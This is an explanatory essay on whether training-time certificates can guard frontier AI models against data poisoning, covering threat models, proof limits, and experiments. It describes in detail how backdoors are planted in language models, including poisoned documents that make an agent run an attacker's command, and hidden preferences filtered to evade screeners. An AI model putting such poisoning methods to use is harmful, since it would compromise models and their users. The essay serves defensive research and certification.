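# Can verifying the training process give guarantees for frontier AI models?

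## What a training-time certificate says

A training-time certificate is a mathematical proof that no data poisoning within a stated limit could have changed a specified aspect of the trained model's behavior. Data poisoning means changing, adding or removing training examples to alter the resulting model. Researchers have such proofs for small models and for some ways of fine-tuning language models (training a finished model further for a narrower purpose). No known proof covers the full training of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day.

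In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) point out that developers train on more public data than they can rigorously check, and that most defences work only against known attacks. Attackers find a way round these defences, and the defenders have to start again. Proofs are of interest because a certificate covers every attack within its limit, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

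### Gradient-based training

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Training starts from some initial values and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program draws a batch, a small group of examples from the dataset, and uses a loss function to score how far the model's outputs fall from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would rise, and it moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of the move. With θ for the parameters, α for the learning rate and L for the loss:

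θ(after) = θ(before) − α × (average gradient of L over the batch)

This is stochastic gradient descent. Current optimisers, such as Adam and Muon, process the gradient further before updating the weights, but the loop is the same.

Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so a poisoned example still has an effect after its batch has passed. It shifts the parameters a little, and the next gradient is computed from the shifted parameters, so the next step differs too, even if its own batch is clean. A proof about training has to account for this effect through the last step.

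Frontier developers run the loop in several stages, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2026) describes for its V4 models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on selected examples from a particular field. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek does the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, producing a specialist model for each. It then trains a single model to match the specialists, a process known as distillation.

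### Attackers and their budgets

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails that users have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and an attacker controls a few of the user accounts. The attacker might have any of three aims. The first is general damage, where the attacker mislabels as many emails as possible to make the filter worse for everyone. The second is a targeted error, such as getting one particular fraudulent invoice into the inbox while leaving the filter otherwise as good as before. The third is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, the filter might let through any email with an odd phrase in the footer. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this backdoor, because the filter works normally on every email without the phrase. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025)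 distinguishes the same three aims, and its example of a backdoor is a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings when a traffic cone is in view.

Researchers use a threat model to describe what the attacker can do, as distinct from what the attacker wants. Two threat models are common. In the bounded model, the attacker can change up to n training examples, moving each input by at most a distance ε and each label by at most ν. In the substitution model, the attacker can replace up to n examples with anything. *Run-Off Election* (2023), on image classifiers, assumes a similarly free attacker, who may insert, delete or modify images. The limit on the attacker's changes is called the poisoning budget, which consists of n, ε and ν in the bounded model and n alone in the substitution model.

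The bounded model suits images and sensor readings, where a small numerical change has an obvious meaning, such as making every pixel slightly lighter. It suits text less well, because changing "do" to "do not" is a tiny edit with a large effect, and an attacker who controls a web page can rewrite all of it anyway. For language models, substitution is usually the more realistic assumption, but it is also harder to prove anything about.

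In both papers, Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the initial parameters, the data and all the training settings. Few real attackers would know all this, but the assumption is needed because a guarantee that relied on secrecy would fail with the first leak. It also means that the proof holds for accidents. A budget of five emails covers five that careless users mislabelled as well as five that a criminal wrote.

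### The certificate as a formula

With these pieces, a certificate is a single statement:

For every dataset D′ in T(D), the model M(D′) has property J on input x.

Sosnin and colleagues set out to prove this condition, though they use different letters. For the spam filter, its parts are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| D | the training dataset | the 10,000 labelled emails |
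| T(D) | every dataset within the poisoning budget | every collection that differs from D in at most 5 emails |
| M | the training procedure, from data to finished parameters | the company's training program, with all its settings |
| x | the input in question | the fraudulent invoice |
| J | the property to guarantee | "goes to the spam folder" |

The symbol M leaves out some conditions. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the order of the data, the initial parameters and settings such as the learning rate stay the same whichever dataset is used. If the company retrains from a different random start, the old certificate does not apply to the new filter. They note that these assumptions can be relaxed, but this takes more computation and gives looser results.

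Even if D is already poisoned, a proof built around it also covers the clean dataset, as long as the budget allows enough substitutions to undo the attack. If the attacker swapped five emails, the clean dataset is five swaps away from D, so it lies inside T(D), and the proof extends to the filter that the company would have got from clean data. A budget that allows only removals covers an attacker who added emails, since removing them restores the clean dataset, but not one who deleted emails.

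J is harder to define for a backdoor because the company does not know the trigger. J has to cover every version of the invoice that an attacker could make by adding a trigger, so someone has to decide in advance which additions count. For an image, these might be any small patch of pixels. For a language model, which accepts any string of text, it is much less clear which additions to include.

One way to try to establish the formula is to retrain on every allowed dataset and check x each time. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) works out how many training runs this takes when the attacker can only delete examples. Training once on all the data and once with each example left out is enough to rule out harm from any single deletion, which for the spam filter means 10,001 runs. When more deletions are allowed, the number of runs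 grows as a power of the dataset's size. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to delete five emails out of 10,000, and an attacker who can substitute emails has practically endless choices for each replacement. A certificate therefore needs an argument that covers all the datasets at once. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), the method of Sosnin and colleagues, provides one by tracking, throughout training, a set that contains all the possible parameter values.

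### Sound, complete and vacuous

Such arguments nearly always involve approximation, and the direction of the error determines whether the result is useful. A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one.

Suppose the filter gives each email a spam score between 0 and 1 and sends anything above 0.5 to the spam folder. Suppose the worst five-email attack would lower the invoice's score to 0.62, so the property holds. A method that proves the score is at least 0.55 certifies the property. A method that can only prove the score is at least 0.3 is still sound because its bound is correct, but it is incomplete because it cannot certify the invoice. A bound of at least 0 is correct but vacuous, because it excludes no possible score. An unsound method might give a bound of at least 0.7, which is the dangerous kind of error because the attack can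 push the score below that.

Sosnin and colleagues use "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete. AGT is a certification method. When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, an attack may exist or the bound may be too loose, so low certified figures are weak evidence that a model is fragile.

### Certified stable and certified correct

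A certificate of this form applies to one input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calls such certificates "pointwise" and contrasts them with earlier guarantees about performance over the whole range of test inputs. Even with a guarantee of 95% accuracy overall, an attacker may still be able to choose one input and get it misclassified. A pointwise certificate rules this out only for the input it covers.

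A pointwise certificate can guarantee that a decision is stable, or that it is also correct. The filter's decision on an email is certified stable if no poisoning within the budget can change it, and certified correct if it is also the right decision. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) formally defines "prediction stability" without reference to the true label, and treats the model's error rate without an attacker separately. Stability is a demanding requirement in that paper because the attacker may choose which training examples to replace based on the particular input.

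Stability alone is easy to get. A filter that ignores its training data and puts every email in the inbox is stable against any amount of poisoning, but it is useless. Papers on classifiers therefore often report the certified fraction, which *Run-Off Election* defines as the share of test inputs that are certifiably correct. Suppose a filter classifies 900 of 1,000 test emails correctly and 700 of its decisions are stable. If 650 decisions are both correct and stable, the certified fraction is 65%. The other 50 stable decisions are wrong, so counting all 700 would overstate the filter's security.

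A certificate can guarantee that a model's output is correct only if someone knows the right answer. Test sets include the right answers, but a new email arriving next week won't come with one. Most of what people ask a language model doesn't either, and there may be many acceptable replies or none that everyone accepts. In live use, therefore, a certificate can generally guarantee only stability.

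### Other things "verifying training" can mean

People use the phrase "verifying training" for at least three claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. The first is that the result is insensitive to tampering, which is what the formula above expresses. The second is that the declared run took place with the stated program, data and amount of computation. Auditors and treaty inspectors deal with proofs of this second claim. The third is that the trained model behaves well.

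None of these implies the others. The spam company could prove that it ran exactly the program it declared on a dataset that contained five poisoned emails. It could have a valid certificate of insensitivity for a filter that blocks newsletters people want, because thousands of honest users had marked them as spam and five poisoned emails would not change the result. And the filter could pass every test of its behaviour while containing a backdoor.

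A large literature on proving properties of finished networks bears on the claim about behaviour. Its methods hold the parameters fixed and analyse how the output can vary with the input. Sosnin and colleagues borrow tools from this literature but stress that the existing algorithms do not carry over directly, because a certificate for training has to account for changes to the data at every step. Here, "certificate" always refers to the claim of insensitivity to tampering.

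### The scale of a frontier run

The spam filter has 10,000 examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. Batches grew to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens, so pretraining took at least about 350,000 steps. The true number is higher because the early batches were smaller. Other models are as large or larger. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan says its model also has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the launch announcement by Kimi (2026).

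Besides being large, a run like DeepSeek's is awkward to write as M(D). It helps that DeepSeek's software gives bit-for-bit reproducible results, so the same data should lead to the same parameters. But DeepSeek also used an automatic monitor that, whenever the loss suddenly jumped, rolled training back a short way and switched for a while to a different method of routing tokens through the network. Poisoned data might cause or prevent such a jump, so a proof would have to cover training both with and without the monitor's intervention.

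Reinforcement learning fits the formula worse than pretraining does. The model writes the answers it learns from, and for tasks without a simple automatic check, DeepSeek has the same network grade them. This leaves no fixed list of examples over which to define a budget. A poisoned pretraining document can change the later training data as well as the parameters. One could define the budget over the prompts and grading instructions, which people prepare in advance, but M would then have to include all the writing and grading of answers.

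For most frontier models, an outsider could not even write down D. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content*, which covers its flagship model, gives the amounts of audio and video only as "More than 1 million hours" each, the top band on the form, which has no upper limit. Kimi K3's parameters are public, but NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists the size of its text and image training data, and the methods of collection and labelling, as "Undisclosed". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data and training compute were among the subjects on which they disclose least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from new questions and a different group of companies, but some developers did withdraw information they had once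 published.

Nobody outside the laboratory can convert a budget of n documents into a share of the dataset, or vice versa, without knowing the dataset's size. Even 0.001% of DeepSeek's pretraining data is 330 million tokens, and an attacker may need much less than that.

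## Attack experiments: how much tampering a certificate must cover

How much tampering a certificate must cover depends on how much a successful attack takes. Researchers measure this by poisoning training data and checking what the finished model does. They used to give the amount as a percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that for simple backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage, and that 250 are enough for models of very different sizes.

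### The 250-document experiments

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so this attacker needs more documents to attack them, and the largest models look like the hardest targets. Souly and colleagues instead held the number of the attacker's documents constant.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72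 models.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's writing by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high.

The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. It also worked with 500 documents, but not with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each dataset that is, and how many documents of that length would fit in a 0.1% budget.

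| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% | 14,000 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% | 12,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% | 48,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
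| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The largest dataset is 43 times the size of the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor with either. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

Souly and colleagues also tested a less crude behavior than gibberish on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took a half-trained copy and continued its training on data that included poisoned examples, which switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain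 number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Making the rate sixteen times higher reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

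Souly and colleagues did not establish whether such backdoors survive the later stages of a realistic training pipeline. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, which directly countered the backdoor, almost removed it. They also did not test whether more complicated behaviors need more documents.

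### Counts and percentages

A budget of 0.1% would cover 155,000 documents in the largest of these datasets and about 20 million in the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. A certificate that covers tampering with 0.1% of those documents would therefore hold even if an attacker had rewritten every Wikipedia article.

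Defending against the gibberish attack doesn't require that much protection. If 250 documents are also enough at DeepSeek's scale, an attacker would need to control only about 0.0000013% of the data. This is an extrapolation, since DeepSeek's corpus is 127 times larger than the largest one Souly and colleagues used. If the number of tampered documents a method can cover grows in proportion to the dataset, covering a tiny percentage may be enough for a frontier model. But a method that can cover at most five documents, regardless of dataset size, falls short by a factor of 50 for both the 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models.

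*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that about 0.13% of comments posted on public web pages would end up in a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to post about 190,000 comments to place 250 poisoned documents. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and considers this feasible with automated posting. The number of comments needed rises only in proportion to the number of documents, so an attacker who can place 250 documents can probably place 1,000, and a certificate that covers exactly 250 would leave no margin.

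Percentages do matter when the attacker wants general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different poisoned shares and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data (not the distance limit of the bounded threat model), and C and a are constants fitted to the experiments. With a fixed number of poisoned documents, ε shrinks as the dataset grows, and the damage shrinks with it, which suggests that clean data dilutes this kind of poison. Both constants change with model size and training time, so the formula gives no single figure for how much damage a given number of poisoned documents does.

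The difference may arise because clean data rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model a different response to the trigger. General damage affects the model's behavior on ordinary text, and every clean document helps correct that behavior.

### Harder backdoors need more documents

The figure of 250 does not hold in every case. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more demanding behavior, in which a command-line agent runs an attacker's command when it sees the trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then gave the models clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Two of the researchers, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, also worked on the 250-document paper.

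In this setting, 250 documents had no effect in any of five runs. With 2,500 documents, the finished agent ran the command on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even though the researchers gave it 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt worked. Three runs with 50,000 documents produced rates of 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8%. These were all single runs, so the differences between them may be mostly luck. When about 500,000 documents made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters.

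Document length does not explain the gap. These documents were much shorter than the ones in the gibberish experiments, but the 2,500 documents together contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make a model write gibberish. Either the behavior is harder to learn or the clean training afterwards removed most of it, and the published runs do not show which. They do show that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive a full pipeline, a question Souly and colleagues had left open.

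The thresholds for fine-tuning also vary, by a factor of fifteen or more between two papers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) covers backdoors that make an agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those examples made up almost half of the data, but success was common from about 1,000. Both papers support Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

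Larger models seem to be easier targets. In Hu and colleagues' experiments at a 0.1% poisoning rate, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, with the same amount of poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. Those experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and had at most a few runs per setting. None of these models is close to frontier size, so the trend is a reason for caution but can't establish how much tampering a frontier model's certificate must cover.

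### What a successful attack rules out

One successful attack within the budget produces a dataset for which the property J fails. The certificate's statement is then false, so no sound method can prove it. In the pretraining setup that Souly and colleagues used, no certificate against the gibberish backdoor can cover a budget of 250 documents.

A tighter proof about ordinary training therefore cannot solve the problem alone. Researchers must find a training procedure that withstands 250 poisoned documents before they can prove that it does. The attack experiments do not rule out such a procedure, because each result applies only to the training method used. There are, however, theoretical limits on how much poisoned data any learning method can tolerate.

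A failed attack establishes much less than a successful one. The 100-document attack failed with one kind of document scattered at random, and a better design might have worked. Hu and colleagues wrote some of their poisoned documents as sample conversations in which an assistant runs the command, and others as ordinary prose stating that the trigger calls for it. With the same model, trigger and share of the data, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with the conversations and 92.7% with the prose. If they had tried only the conversations, the model would have looked nearly safe. A certificate has to hold against the best attack within the budget, which may be one that experimenters haven't tried.

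In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note that almost all the work they reviewed concerns attacks that insert or replace text, and that few studies examine deletion. The published thresholds are therefore almost no help in deciding how many deletions a certificate should cover.

For pretraining, a reasonable target is a certificate that covers tampering with at least several hundred documents, and preferably thousands, whatever the size of the corpus. For fine-tuning, the experiments suggest covering at least 100 examples, and about 1,000 for some behaviors. These are minimums, because a better attack would need fewer documents but wouldn't reduce the number an attacker can place.

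### Tampering spread through a whole dataset

All the attacks so far add a limited number of bad examples to a larger clean dataset. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and showed that training a student model on strings of numbers could give it a preference for owls. The numbers came from a teacher model that already had this preference. The effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher came from different model families, so it looked like a risk mainly for developers who train a model on the output of a closely related one.

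In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) built the same kind of data for an experiment on defences. They gave a model a hidden preference for pandas or eagles, had it write number sequences, and threw out any output that mentioned the animal, so a reader looking for poisoned examples would find only numbers.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect between unrelated models and with ordinary training data. The researchers took the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers, and had a teacher model write new answers. They gave the teacher hidden instructions to love a particular target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to keep its answers short. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns, and every answer in which another language model detected any warmth toward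 the target. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, in the United Kingdom version, the answer to a question about what an API is was "A software intermediary."

The researchers fine-tuned four models on the filtered poisoned data and asked each 50 variations of a question about its favorite religion, country or leader. These models often named the target, including when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on answers written by Google's Gemma 3. Models trained on comparable answers from a teacher without the hidden instructions almost never did.

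Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data before training. Some looked for unusual word frequencies or for outliers in a numerical representation of the text. In another, the researchers told a language model the target and exactly how the attack worked, then had it screen the data. In another, a language model reworded every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after each of the last two defences, with random removal of 10% of the data for comparison.

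| Target | Random removal | Informed screening | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed screener flagged less than 6% of each dataset, although in control tests the same approach caught all the poisoned examples from several older attacks. Rewording cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, a larger effect than the paper's description of "marginal reductions" suggests. The researchers also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison, which no defender would have. This removed the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the other three at 34% to 56%. Defences can weaken the attack, but none of the 11 stopped it reliably.

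The experiments are limited because the datasets in the main tests contained only short, poisoned answers, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. They found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This contrasts with Souly and colleagues' results, but it fits the idea that clean data dilutes a behavior that needs no trigger. A standing preference shows up in answers to ordinary questions, which clean examples also influence.

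To cover the main Phantom Transfer attack, a budget that counts altered examples would have to include the whole dataset. In the substitution model, n would equal the size of the dataset, and T(D) would contain every possible dataset of that size. A model could then pass only if its behavior did not depend on its training data at all, like the spam filter that puts everything in the inbox. The bounded model allows a small change to every example, but it needs a measure of distance that places a biased teacher's answer close to the corresponding answer from a neutral teacher. Text has no obvious measure of that kind.

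One alternative is to limit the number of corrupted sources instead of the number of corrupted examples. Narang and colleagues point out that a supplier can corrupt everything it delivers, which a limit on individual examples wouldn't cover. They assume that a developer buys data for the same task from several suppliers and knows who provided what. The developer trains one model on each supplier's data and has the models write new training answers together, keeping mainly what they agree on. A fresh model then learns from those answers. In the panda and eagle experiment, the fresh model's excess preference for the two animals was only about half a percentage point.

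Their method comes with no certificate, but a certificate's budget could also count corrupt suppliers, for example "any one of ten suppliers may be corrupt". Partition aggregation, which trains separate models and combines their predictions by vote, could in principle use such a budget if each model learned from a single supplier. The count would be meaningful only if the suppliers were independent. One actor could pose as several suppliers, as Narang and colleagues acknowledge, and it is hard to define a single source for text collected from the open web.

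## Theorems: what nonconvexity and training length rule out

No known theorem rules out a certificate that covers several hundred poisoned documents in a frontier training run. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, and the effect of a small change to the data can in principle grow exponentially over a long run, but each of these results rules out one approach and leaves others open. Learning theory also limits how much poisoning a learner can withstand, whatever the method, but these limits don't determine whether its robustness can be proved.

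### NP-hardness

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a linear function of its input, which is easy to analyze. But even 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and an exact verifier has to account, in effect, for every combination that the inputs in question can produce.

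A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many timetabling and packing problems. "Fast" means that the running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The usual citation for NP-hardness in ReLU networks is *Reluplex* (2017).

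Answering exact questions about training is at least as hard as verifying a network exactly. If the learning rate is zero, training returns the initial network unchanged, and proving that no trigger in some range can fool the model amounts to verifying that network exactly. Similar problems arise at realistic learning rates. Each step of AGT requires the largest and smallest gradients that any allowed combination of parameters, inputs and labels could produce, and Sosnin and colleagues note that finding these exactly is NP-hard in general.

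These results apply to methods that must get the exact answer in every case. An exact solver can still be fast on the networks people care about. *Reluplex* itself presents one that was tested on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could.

A sound method can also give up exactness. In the earlier spam example, NP-hardness makes it implausible that a fast method could always find exact worst-case scores, such as the invoice's 0.62. It doesn't rule out a fast method that proves the bound of 0.55, which is enough to certify the invoice. AGT similarly uses gradient bounds that are wider than necessary, which can make the final result much looser but never false.

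Any fast, sound method will almost certainly fail to certify some safe models. We can't infer from NP-hardness how many such models there are, or whether they include any that a developer would want to train.

### How a small change grows during training

The length of training is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a company trains a model twice, once on clean data and once on poisoned data, with the same initial parameters, settings and data order. Let d(t) be the distance between the two sets of parameters after t steps. Each batch has b examples, of which the attacker has replaced n, and no example's gradient is longer than G. Developers can enforce this limit by clipping, which shrinks any longer gradient to length G.

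Two effects can widen the gap at each step. The runs compute their gradients at different parameters, so they would move differently even on identical batches. Let q be the largest factor by which a step on the same clean batch can stretch the distance between two points. The replaced examples then add their own effect. Each has a weight of 1/b in the average, and replacing one gradient of length at most G with another changes the sum by at most 2G. With a learning rate of α, this gives:

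d(t+1) ≤ q × d(t) + 2αGn/b, starting from d(0) = 0

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used a recurrence of this kind to explain why models trained for a reasonable time do about as well on new data as on their training data. They showed that replacing one training example changes the trained model very little.

The value of q depends on the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters. A loss is β-smooth if moving the parameters by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. It is convex if it is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys, and μ-strongly convex if its upward curvature is at least μ everywhere. The table gives the resulting bound on the gap in units of 2αGn/b, the most that one step's replaced examples can add to the gap. It assumes αμ = 0.01 in the strongly convex case and αβ = 0.01 in the general case.

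| Loss | q | Condition on α | Bound after 1,000 steps | Bound after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex and smooth | 1 − αμ | at most 1/β | 100 | 100 |
| Convex and smooth | 1 | at most 2/β | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Smooth only | 1 + αβ | none | 2.1 million | about 10⁴³⁴ |

In the strongly convex case, each step shrinks the old gap by 1%, so the gap levels off where the shrinkage cancels the new disturbance. The limit is 2Gn/(μb), however long training lasts. One technical problem is that a strongly convex loss has arbitrarily large gradients far from its minimum. Hardt and colleagues deal with this by moving the parameters back into a bounded region after each step, which cannot increase the distance between two runs. A practical example of a strongly convex problem is fine-tuning only the last layer of a network, with a standard classification loss and a penalty on large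 weights.

Training a whole neural network is a nonconvex problem, so only the last row of the table can apply to it. That row also assumes smoothness, which a ReLU network lacks because its gradient jumps when a ReLU switches on or off. A bound of 10⁴³⁴ units is vacuous, and clipping alone gives a better one. Clipping limits each run to moving at most αG per step, so the gap after T steps is at most 2αGT. If the attacker replaces one example in each batch of 1,000, this comes to 1 million units after 1,000 steps, less than the 2.1 million in the table. But this bound also holds for two runs with no data in common, so it can't show that a small amount of poison has a small effect.

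The recurrence assumes that every batch contains n replaced examples, but an attacker with 250 documents in a large corpus could reach only a few batches. If training reads each document once, each batch holds 1,000 documents, and the loss is convex, the whole attack can move the final parameters by at most αG/2, or half the length of one full step. This bound holds however long training lasts. Without convexity, a disturbance in the first of 1,000 steps can grow by a factor of about 21,000 by the end, while one in the last step doesn't grow at all.

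Hardt and colleagues benefit from this difference because they average over a random data order, in which the one changed example is unlikely to come up early. A certificate for a fixed order doesn't have that advantage, because it must cover the dataset in which the poison is in the first batch.

#### Smaller steps

Lowering the learning rate during training slows the growth of disturbances. Hardt and colleagues analyze rates of at most c/t at step t, for a constant c. A disturbance at step s can then grow by a factor of at most about (T/s)^(βc) by step T, so the bound grows as a power of the training length instead of exponentially. If βc is 1, the bound on the total gap after 100,000 steps is 10 million of the table's units, compared with 10⁴³⁴ without the lowering.

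Much of the improvement comes from training less. The growth depends mainly on β times the sum of the learning rates, and in this example the sum over 100,000 shrinking steps equals that of only about 1,200 steps at the table's constant rate. Large training runs usually lower the rate much more slowly than c/t, because they would otherwise make little progress in the later stages.

Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, also slows the gap's growth. Hardt and colleagues show that a decay rate of λ reduces the growth factor to 1 + α(β − λ), so the gap shrinks once λ exceeds β. But decay that strong makes the whole objective strongly convex and would probably prevent a large network from learning much.

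#### Why real runs may grow less

The factor 1 + αβ is the largest growth per step that smoothness allows. For the gap to grow that fast throughout, the loss would have to curve downward as sharply as possible at every step, in the direction that separates the two runs. Where the loss curves upward, small steps bring the runs closer together. A real network's loss curves up in some directions and down in others, so the gap could grow far more slowly than the bound allows.

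The distance between parameters can also overstate how differently two models behave. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, may move the parameters a long way without changing the function the network computes.

The certificate has to hold for every run the attacker could cause, so a developer can't prove it by measuring the growth in one clean run. The proof needs a limit on the curvature over all the parameters those runs might reach. If those parameters lie in a small region, this limit may be much lower than β. But the region's size depends on how much the gap has already grown, so a loose bound early in training makes every later bound looser. The theorem therefore rules out a useful certificate from general smoothness alone over a long nonconvex run, but a certificate that uses more information about the particular network and data remains possible.

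### How much poisoning any learner can survive

The growth bound depends on ordinary gradient descent, and a developer who wanted a certificate could train another way. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies what any learner could achieve against an attacker who knows which input the model will face and replaces training examples to make it fail there. The learner has to classify most inputs correctly despite such attacks. The paper assumes that some rule in the class under study classifies everything correctly, and that the learner could approximate it well given enough clean data.

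They found that certified learning is possible whenever the attacker's share of the data shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. Their method, a form of partition aggregation, trains about √(Bm) models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote, where m is the number of training examples and B is the number the attacker can replace. For example, with 1 million examples and 100 replacements, it would train 10,000 models on 100 examples each. The attacker could corrupt at most 100 models, or 1% of the votes. If 7,000 models voted for the winning answer, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 2,000 to take away its majority.

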